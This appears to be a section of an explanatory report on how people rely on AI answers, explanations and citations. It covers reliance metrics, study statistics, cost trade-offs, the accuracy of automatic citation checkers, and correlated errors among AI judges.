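The usual definition of overreliance can lead to odd conclusions. Across all four groups, Mishra and colleagues' participants overrode 30.5% of the AI's verdicts, and about two-thirds of the verdicts they overrode were right. They would have scored higher by accepting every verdict, which suggests that they relied on the AI too little, yet by the usual definition they relied on it too much.

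In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish two mistakes: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and following it in the wrong cases. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how often each kind of case turns out well.

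The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 60 of them. Each AI answer cites a page. The page supports the AI's answer on 50 questions, and the AI is right on 45 of these. The page doesn't support the answer on the other 50, and the AI is right on 15 of these. The person follows the AI on 40 of the supported answers and 30 of the unsupported ones.

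| Strategy | Expected correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follow the AI (the baseline) | 60 |
| Follow the AI only when the page supports it (the benchmark) | 80 |
| Follow the AI 70 times, choosing supported answers first | 72 |
| What the person did | 60 |

The baseline is the better of two simple rules, always following the AI or never following it. The benchmark is 20 decisions higher, so the citations could add at most 20, and the person gains none of them.

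In the third row, the person followed the AI 70 times, but the ideal number was 50. Even with the best choice of which 70 answers to accept, the person would make eight fewer correct decisions than at the ideal number. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss, and it is 8/20, or 40% of the possible gain. The person also lost another 12 correct decisions by accepting some unsupported answers and rejecting some supported ones. This is discrimination loss, and it is 12/20, or 60%.

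Telling people how accurate the AI is might reduce reliance loss, while reducing discrimination loss requires helping them tell good answers from bad ones, which is the purpose of an aid. Guo and colleagues admit that a remedy aimed at one loss will probably also affect the other.

They applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from the US law school admission test and suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led people to rely on the AI too much. In the new analysis, people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this caused very little of their loss in performance. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

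In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely higher than the baseline because the AI was so much better than the participants that their judgment could add little. No explanation could have made a participant and the AI together much better than the AI alone, so the experiment was a poor test of whether explanations can do that.

The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, concerned the risk that defendants would be rearrested. People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss than people who saw it immediately. Calculating Schemmer and colleagues' ratios requires asking people for a first answer, and this result suggests that asking can change how much they rely on the AI.

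The benchmark can be hard to estimate. If every question is different, the researchers see each one only a few times and can't know how often answers like it are right. If they use hindsight, the ideal decision-maker chooses correctly every time, which overstates how well it could do. Guo and colleagues calculate this score as an upper limit, then group similar cases to get a lower one.

A balanced study can also distort the benchmark, because it removes any connection between faulty aids and wrong answers that exists in the product.

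### Could a difference be due to chance?

In the invented results at the start of this section, a sound aid raises acceptance of right answers by 10 percentage points and lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 25. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the aid's effect depends on whether the answer is right.

Accuracy can improve without such an interaction. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, a statistically significant increase on the planned one-sided test. But the researchers found no clear evidence that explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong verdicts differently. Since 75% of the verdicts were right, people could improve their score just by agreeing more often.

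The size of an interaction can depend on the scale. In the invented results, replacing a faulty aid with a sound one raises accuracy by 20 points on right answers (from 75% to 95%) and by 40 points on wrong ones (from 15% to 55%), a large interaction in percentage points. But Kim and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues both used logistic models, which compare odds. On that scale there is almost no interaction, because the odds of a correct decision rise by a factor of 6.3 on right answers (from 3 to 19) and 6.9 on wrong ones (from 0.18 to 1.22). Both calculations are correct, but a company needs to know how many users will make mistakes, so a study should always report the percentages as well.

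If 150 people answer 12 questions each, the 1,800 answers give less information about the average acceptance rate than answers from 1,800 different people would, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. A very trusting person, for example, may accept the AI's answer all 12 times, and the last few responses then add little. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, 12 of them give about as much information about that average as six answers from different people.

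The same applies to questions, because one confusing question can mislead hundreds of participants. Both research teams therefore used mixed-effects models, which allow each person and each question to have their own baseline. Mishra and colleagues found that accuracy varied a lot from car to car but hardly at all from person to person, perhaps because the gains people made by trusting correct verdicts were offset by their losses from trusting wrong ones. They estimate that if people judge an average car correctly 65% of the time, they would be right only about 42% of the time on a car one standard deviation harder.

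Recruiting more people doesn't make up for having too few questions. In the 3,840 decisions Mishra and colleagues collected, people overrode wrong verdicts 46.5% of the time when the AI's separate verdicts disagreed and 31.2% when they agreed. But the experiment included only eight wrongly judged cars of each kind, and when the researchers compared cars instead of decisions, the gap could have been due to chance. A citation study with a dozen questions has the same weakness. If every question appears in every cell, the comparison between cells is fair, but the results may not hold for other questions.

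The more participants a study has, the smaller the effect it can detect. With 240 people, Mishra and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a 3.7-percentage-point difference in accuracy between two halves of the group. Showing the separate verdicts raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The researchers rightly don't treat this as proof that the verdicts had no effect.

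Interactions are harder to detect because they are differences between differences. If each cell has 300 independent responses and acceptance is close to 50%, the difference between two cells has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the difference between two such differences has a margin of about 11. In a design with two groups for each of two features, researchers need four times as many people to detect an interaction as to detect an overall effect of the same size. Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations, sources and the correctness of the answer had a combined effect beyond those of each pair, and found no significant one on any measure. With 308 people, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

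### From cells to a product

A product doesn't produce all the combinations equally often. To predict how an aid will work in practice, researchers have to weight the result for each combination by how often that combination occurs.

Suppose an audit finds that 80% of a product's answers are right, and that the aid is sound for 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The table combines these shares, which are also invented, with the results from the start of this section.

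| Answer and aid | Questions per 1,000 | Correct decisions without aids | Correct decisions with aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, sound | 720 | 612 | 684 |
| Right, faulty | 80 | 68 | 60 |
| Wrong, sound | 80 | 24 | 44 |
| Wrong, faulty | 120 | 36 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 | 806 |

The aids raise overall accuracy from 74% to 80.6%. Nearly all of this gain comes from right answers, on which accuracy rises from 85% to 93%. On wrong answers it rises only from 30% to 31%, because the harm from faulty aids cancels out almost all the help from sound ones.

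A study that used only aids without errors would have reported 87% accuracy overall and 55% on wrong answers. The company might then expect users to catch more than half of the product's mistakes, but they will catch fewer than a third.

A simple average of the cells in a balanced study would also be misleading. If every cell counts equally, accuracy is 57.5% without aids and 60% with them. This gain of 2.5 points is much smaller than the 6.6 points that users of this product would get, because the average gives too little weight to the most common combination, a right answer with a sound aid.

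People's accuracy on wrong answers depends heavily on the share of those answers whose aids are sound. If that share is *s*, accuracy is 15% + 40% × *s*. When *s* is 37.5%, accuracy is 30%, the same as without aids. The product's share is 40%, only just above that threshold, so slightly worse citations would make the aids harmful on wrong answers.

An audit has to be large to measure this share precisely. If 20% of the answers are wrong, checking 250 answers yields about 50 wrong ones. An estimate of 40% from those 50 has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so the true share could be well above or below 37.5%. Ordinary citation audits may not help, because they count it as a failure when a cited page contradicts a wrong answer.

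The weight given to right and wrong AI answers can also change which aid looks best. Half of the AI's answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment were wrong. The next table uses the acceptance rates they measured to show what overall accuracy would be with a system that is right 90% of the time.

| What came with the answer | AI right 50% of the time, as tested | AI right 90% of the time, calculated |
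|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People in the experiment were most accurate when answers came with sources alone. With the more accurate system, explanations alone do better than sources alone, because explanations did more to persuade people to accept right answers. This assumes that people would respond to each kind of answer the same way if mistakes were rarer, which may not be true. The sources were also all real and relevant, so the figures for sources may be too high for a product with faulty ones.

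### When wrong answers cost more

Overall accuracy counts every mistake equally. But a user who rejects a correct answer may only lose a few minutes searching for another, while one who accepts a wrong answer about a medicine's dose may be harmed.

In the hypothetical product, users without aids reject 120 right answers and accept 140 wrong ones per 1,000 questions. With aids, they reject 56 right answers and accept 138 wrong ones. The table gives the total loss, counting each rejected right answer as one unit.

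| Cost of accepting a wrong answer | Total without aids | Total with aids | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 194 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,520 | 1,436 | 6% |
| 100 | 14,120 | 13,856 | 2% |

The aids reduce the total cost in every row, but the reduction shrinks from a quarter to almost nothing as wrong answers become more harmful. The aids would be well worth having in a quiz app but would barely reduce the main danger when users ask medical questions.

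The conclusion can also reverse. If the aids were sound for only 20% of wrong answers instead of 40%, users would accept 154 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, 14 more than without aids, although overall accuracy would still rise from 74% to 79%. The company would then do better to remove the aids if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

Using the aids also takes time. If the original aids add ten seconds to every question, users spend 10,000 extra seconds per 1,000 questions to make 66 more correct decisions. That is about two and a half minutes per additional correct decision, which may be too much for trivia but very little for a medical question.

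The used-car results allow a similar calculation with real data. With the fullest display, people wrongly rejected the AI's verdict in 17.0% of all decisions, down from 24.2% when they saw only the overall verdict. They wrongly accepted it in 16.1%, up from 14.1%. The fullest display therefore does more harm than good if accepting a wrong verdict is more than about three and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That threshold is very uncertain, because the increase in wrongly accepted verdicts could be due to chance.

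## What makes a faulty explanation or citation easier to catch?

A faulty explanation or citation is easier to catch when the user can compare it with something else, such as the source text or an argument for the opposite answer. A program can also do part of the checking. But both kinds of help take up people's time and may lead them to reject more right answers.

### Passages, full sources and explanations

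Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details, such as where a study took place, that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

| What participants saw | Time per answer | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
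|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 9% | 26% | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 16% | 19% | 83.1% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 2% | 60% | 80.8% |

The rejection and acceptance columns can be calculated from the paper's overall figures if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The times cover only correct decisions.

Explanations saved the most time, and people who read them rejected hardly any right answers. But these people accepted three in five wrong answers, and felt about as sure of their decisions as the other groups did. The paragraphs saved 13 seconds compared with the full article but led people to reject more right answers, perhaps because the fact they needed was sometimes missing. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance.

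Explanations did little harm when the answer was a single fact, but when the answer was a list or a summary, people who saw explanations were clearly less accurate than people who had the full article.

The study's design may have made explanations look worse than they are. The researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected instead. They also told participants that "a different AI will check the answer", when the same model had written both the answers and the explanations. People who believe a second system has checked an answer have good reason to accept it. The paragraphs, by contrast, came straight from the article, so they could be incomplete but not invented.

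The researchers also excluded articles for which participants had barely opened the material, so the results describe people who look at an aid, which many users of real products don't do.

An older experiment found a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims came from a game in which players write claims to fool each other. ChatGPT judged 78% of them correctly.

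| What participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict with explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

People who saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation rejected 13% of correct verdicts and accepted 65% of wrong ones. They took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for people who read the paragraphs. The paragraph readers saw no verdict, but they misjudged 21% of the claims that ChatGPT got right.

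People took 2.7 minutes per claim when shown both the paragraphs and the explanation, and did no better overall than with the paragraphs alone. One reason may be that ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same paragraphs, so a poor search weakened both. When the paragraphs lacked some of the necessary evidence, ChatGPT's verdict was right for only 68% of claims, compared with 80% when the evidence was complete.

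When people saw only the explanation and overruled a wrong verdict, their most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. People who also saw the paragraphs mostly relied on those instead.

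*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested ten forms of help for people checking sentences written by Google's Gemini model. It focused on sentences that its AI fact-checker was unsure about. Search results and quoted evidence helped people when the fact-checker was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong, but adding the fact-checker's verdict, explanation and confidence led to overreliance. But as people got better with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate.

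All three studies fit the argument that an aid helps when it lets people verify the answer. But an aid that makes people more critical isn't always worth having. Suppose Irons and colleagues' system had been right 95% of the time, and people had accepted and rejected answers at the same rates as in the experiment. Per 1,000 answers, people shown paragraphs would accept about 20 fewer wrong answers than people shown explanations, but they would reject about 132 more right ones. The paragraphs would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least 6.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

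### Arguments for and against

Si and colleagues showed some people ChatGPT's best case for a claim alongside its best case against it. Compared with people who saw a one-sided explanation, this group was more accurate when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong (56% vs. 35%) but less accurate when it was right (73% vs. 87%). At these rates, showing both sides leads to more correct decisions only if the system is right less than 60% of the time.

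The drawback of two-sided arguments is that a model can argue well for the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins. The model correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but when arguing for it, the model repeated "third" and attributed this to Wikipedia. In other cases the model failed to argue one of the sides, and both arguments supported the same conclusion. People gave this agreement as their reason for about 27% of their judgments.

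Palod and colleagues compared more forms of explanation in their experiment with exam problems.

| What came with the solution | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.6% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 25.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 32.3% | 46.9% |

The paper claims that only arguments for and against led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than with no explanation. But its figures show that summaries did this too, and full traces did so very slightly. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point drop from 54.2% to 46.9% has a margin of error of roughly 14 points and could easily be due to chance. The main results don't include the time each form of explanation took, which matters because a full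 reasoning trace can be very long.

In both experiments, showing people arguments for both sides instead of just one led them to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more right ones.

Participants were poor judges of which explanations showed how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided arguments helpful for this in 83% of cases, although a different model had written them afterwards, and the reasoning traces in 57%. Finding a trace unhelpful seems to have made people more careful. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% and judged 56% correctly.

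A simpler way to show an alternative is to display the model's two most likely answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), this raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the AI got right. On questions the AI got wrong, the gain was 5 points and could have been due to chance.

### How a program checks a citation

A full automatic check of a citation has four steps:

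1. **Confirm that the source exists.** The program requests the link, or splits a reference into title, authors, year and other details and looks for a match in databases.
2. **Fetch the source.** It downloads the page or article and extracts the text.
3. **Find the relevant passage.** It searches the text for the part that deals with the claim.
4. **Judge the support.** A language model compares the passage with the claim and decides whether the passage supports it fully, partly or not at all.

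Suppose an AI answers that Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics three times and links to a page about the 1924 Games. The page exists and the program can fetch it. In the third step, the program finds a sentence about Paris hosting in 1924, and in the fourth it should determine that this sentence doesn't establish the total. A wrong answer supported by an outdated list would pass all four steps, because the program checks the claim only against the cited page.

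Each step in checking a citation can fail. A database may lack a real book, a paywall may block the download, and the search may miss the sentence that matters. If each of four steps works 95% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole check works about 81% of the time.

Some checkers do only part of this. The system in *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks only whether the works cited in a scientific paper exist and whether the references give their details correctly. It reads a reference from a PDF, looks for it among references it has already verified, and then searches the web. If that fails, it consults scholarly sources such as Google Scholar and publishers' pages.

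### How accurate are the checkers?

Among references from real papers, CiteAudit caught 444 of the 467 faulty ones (95%) and wrongly flagged 149 of the 2,889 genuine ones (5%). Genuine references were much more common, so a quarter of its 593 flags were wrong.

Shi and colleagues also tested general-purpose models on the same task. GPT-5.2 did well on a test set of verified references and deliberately altered ones, flagging none of the 3,586 genuine references. But on references from real papers, it wrongly flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 genuine ones, almost half.

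The commercial checker GPTZero caught 72% of the faulty references in both sets, but its false alarms on genuine references rose from 17% to 47%. The researchers nevertheless describe the two sets of results as consistent, though their statistical comparison covered only the faulty references. References in real papers are often incomplete or oddly formatted, so testing a checker on clean ones can make it look far more reliable than it is.

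Letting a citation checker mark a reference as uncertain can reduce false alarms. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes CiteTracer, a system that uses this third verdict for cases such as an author listed as "Kate" in one place and "Katherine" in another. In a test on artificial errors, CiteTracer caught 1,154 of 1,156 altered references. It wrongly called 34 of 1,023 sound references fabricated and marked another 24 as uncertain. GPT-5.5 caught 1,118 of the altered references and wrongly flagged 60 sound ones.

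CiteTracer also flagged 97% of 957 references that conference organisers had identified as fabricated. That set contained no genuine references, so the result doesn't measure how often the system wrongly flags real papers. GPT-5.2 and GPTZero did badly on that measure in the other study. The artificial errors also included wrong page numbers and publishers. An editor may want to correct those, but they seldom stop a reader from finding the work.

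Other studies have tested the fourth step, judging support, by comparing a model's judgments with people's. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a DeepSeek model judged whether quotations supported 70 medical claims. It agreed with one person in 91% of cases and with another in 89%, and the two people agreed with each other in 91%. Both people confirmed all 30 quotations that the model had called fully supporting. That is encouraging, but with only 30 quotations, a model whose approvals were wrong 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of having them all confirmed.

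*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports similar agreement. Its AI judges matched one person's labels for 80% to 90% of claims, depending on the model, while two people matched each other for 88%. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini with the majority view of three people. Kappa scores, where zero means chance agreement and one means perfect agreement, ranged from 0.79 to 0.88.

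A larger test was less favourable. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and human assessors judge how well cited passages supported 6,742 sentences. The two chose the same level of support (full, partial or none) only 56% of the time. GPT-4o found no support in 18% of cases, compared with 35% for the assessors, so a user relying on it would have accepted many citations that a person had rejected.

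The human assessors may have been wrong in some cases. When another person judged 537 of the sentences and passages again, the second person's labels agreed more with GPT-4o's (a kappa of 0.27) than with the first assessor's (0.07). The task was harder than judging a short quotation, because the sentences often combined several facts and the passages ran to 500 characters or more. Agreement with one human judge is therefore only a rough measure of accuracy, and a score from one kind of text may not apply to another.

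### What is a "checked" label worth?

The reliability of a checker's verdict depends on how common faulty citations are. If 10 of 100 citations are faulty, and a checker catches eight of them but also flags nine of the 90 sound ones, then eight of its 17 flags are correct.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty citations | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound citations | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

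Only eight of the 17 flagged citations are faulty, so a user who throws out all 17 also loses nine sound ones. A user who instead reads the 17 flagged pages finds eight of the ten faults with about a sixth of the reading needed to check everything. Two of the 83 citations that pass are still faulty, so a citation labeled "checked" has about a 2.4% chance of being faulty, down from 10% without the check.

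The same checker gives different results where faults are more common, as they are in some AI-written research reports. If 40 of 100 citations are faulty, it flags 38, and 32 of those are faulty. But eight of the 62 citations that pass are also faulty, so a citation labeled "checked" now has a 13% chance of being faulty.

Fabricated references are so rare in published papers that most of a checker's flags could be false alarms. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the Lancet audit covered 97.1 million references, so it flagged only about one in 24,000 as fabricated. At CiteAudit's false-alarm rate of 5%, a checker would flag more than 1,200 sound references for every fabricated one. Even if 0.27% of references are invented, as Zhao and colleagues estimated for the same archive, there would be about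 20 false alarms for each one caught. A journal could use such a checker to choose which references an editor looks up, but not to reject papers automatically.

A "checked" label on a citation is meant to help users catch errors, but it can be wrong, and it may lead them to skip a page they would otherwise have read. Users may also take it to mean that somebody compared the page with the claim, even if the program only confirmed that the page exists. In that case, "page found" is a more accurate label.

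Designers should therefore test labels with the same crossed design as other aids. Right and wrong answers would each come with a sound or faulty citation, and each citation would have a "checked" label, a warning or no label, for a total of 12 conditions. The most important comparison is between faulty citations with a "checked" label and the same citations without one, because it shows whether the label stops people from finding the fault.

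Thakur and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about labels. Some of their assessors saw GPT-4o's label before giving their own, and they agreed with it 72% of the time, compared with 56% for those who hadn't seen it. The label may have swayed them or helped them notice something they would have missed. The two conditions also covered different topics, so the label may not explain the whole gap.

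### Critiques written by AI

Unlike a label, a critique tells the user what is supposedly wrong. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), people who reviewed code with help from a model called CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone. But models raised trivial complaints and invented bugs much more often than people did. The models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, so reducing false alarms may mean missing more errors.

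*CoCoReviewBench* (2026) describes AI reviewers that criticised the figures in scientific papers although they had received only the text. A reader who knew the reviewers had not seen the figures would ignore these comments, but others might find them convincing because they are so detailed.

If an AI critique points out a fault that doesn't exist, people may reject a right answer, so a study of AI critiques needs right answers as well as wrong ones. Tests of tools that help people critique explanations themselves need sound explanations for the same reason. In *ExCritique* (2026), people found more of the problematic AI explanations with an interactive visual tool than with a simpler one. That is an improvement as long as they don't also find fault with more of the sound ones.

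### Does the checking ever end?

Users don't need certainty in practice, so they don't have to check every check. An answer may need a citation, and the citation may need a checker that can itself be wrong, but users only have to decide whether one more check is worth the effort. Each additional check helps less than the one before.

In the example above, two of the 83 citations that passed were faulty. Suppose a second checker reviews those 83 and a third reviews whatever passes the second, each as accurate as the first and making its mistakes independently. Suppose also that a person takes two minutes to settle each flag and that running the programs costs nothing.

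| Check | Faulty citations caught | Sound citations flagged | Human time per faulty citation caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 of 10 | 9 | 4 minutes |
| Second | 1.6 of 2 | 8.1 | 12 minutes |
| Third | 0.32 of 0.4 | 7.3 | 48 minutes |

The fractions are averages over many sets of 100 citations. The third check is worth adding only if the harm from a faulty citation would outweigh 48 minutes of work, as it may in a court filing.

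The calculation depends heavily on the checkers being independent. A second checker that overlooks most of the same faults as the first might catch 0.4 faulty citations instead of 1.6. The 1.6 it misses would then have two "checked" labels, and a user might trust them more than before.

AI judges often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, independent errors would coincide in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, they would coincide in about 5% of cases, so each judge would share more than half of its mistakes with the other.

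Hossain and colleagues convert the average error correlation, *ρ*, into an effective number of judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the actual number of judges. For the three models, this is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, so asking all three provides much less independent evidence than it seems to. The test concerned preferences between responses, and the correlation may be different for citations.

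Using a different company's model may not help much. In the same study, errors were about as strongly correlated between models from different companies as between three of Google's models, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer. Different kinds of systems can also share weaknesses. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of automatic judge.

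A second checker has to be accurate as well as independent. Hossain and colleagues found that smaller, weaker models shared few errors with the leading ones. But a majority vote of five weaker models and six leading ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

A more promising second check is to have a program search the cited page for the exact sentence quoted in the answer, because the result doesn't depend on another model's assessment. A match shows that the quotation is real, though not that it supports the claim.

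People can also provide a fairly independent check. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the AI judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while a majority vote of people judged 80.6% correctly. But people did better on the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about (71.3%, compared with 60.5%). Passing only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the people search evidence raised it to 91.3%. That is about 69 more correct judgments than the AI made alone, or one for every four sentences people checked. Several people judged each sentence, so whether the extra check was worth it depends on what they were paid and how much harm a wrong judgment would do.
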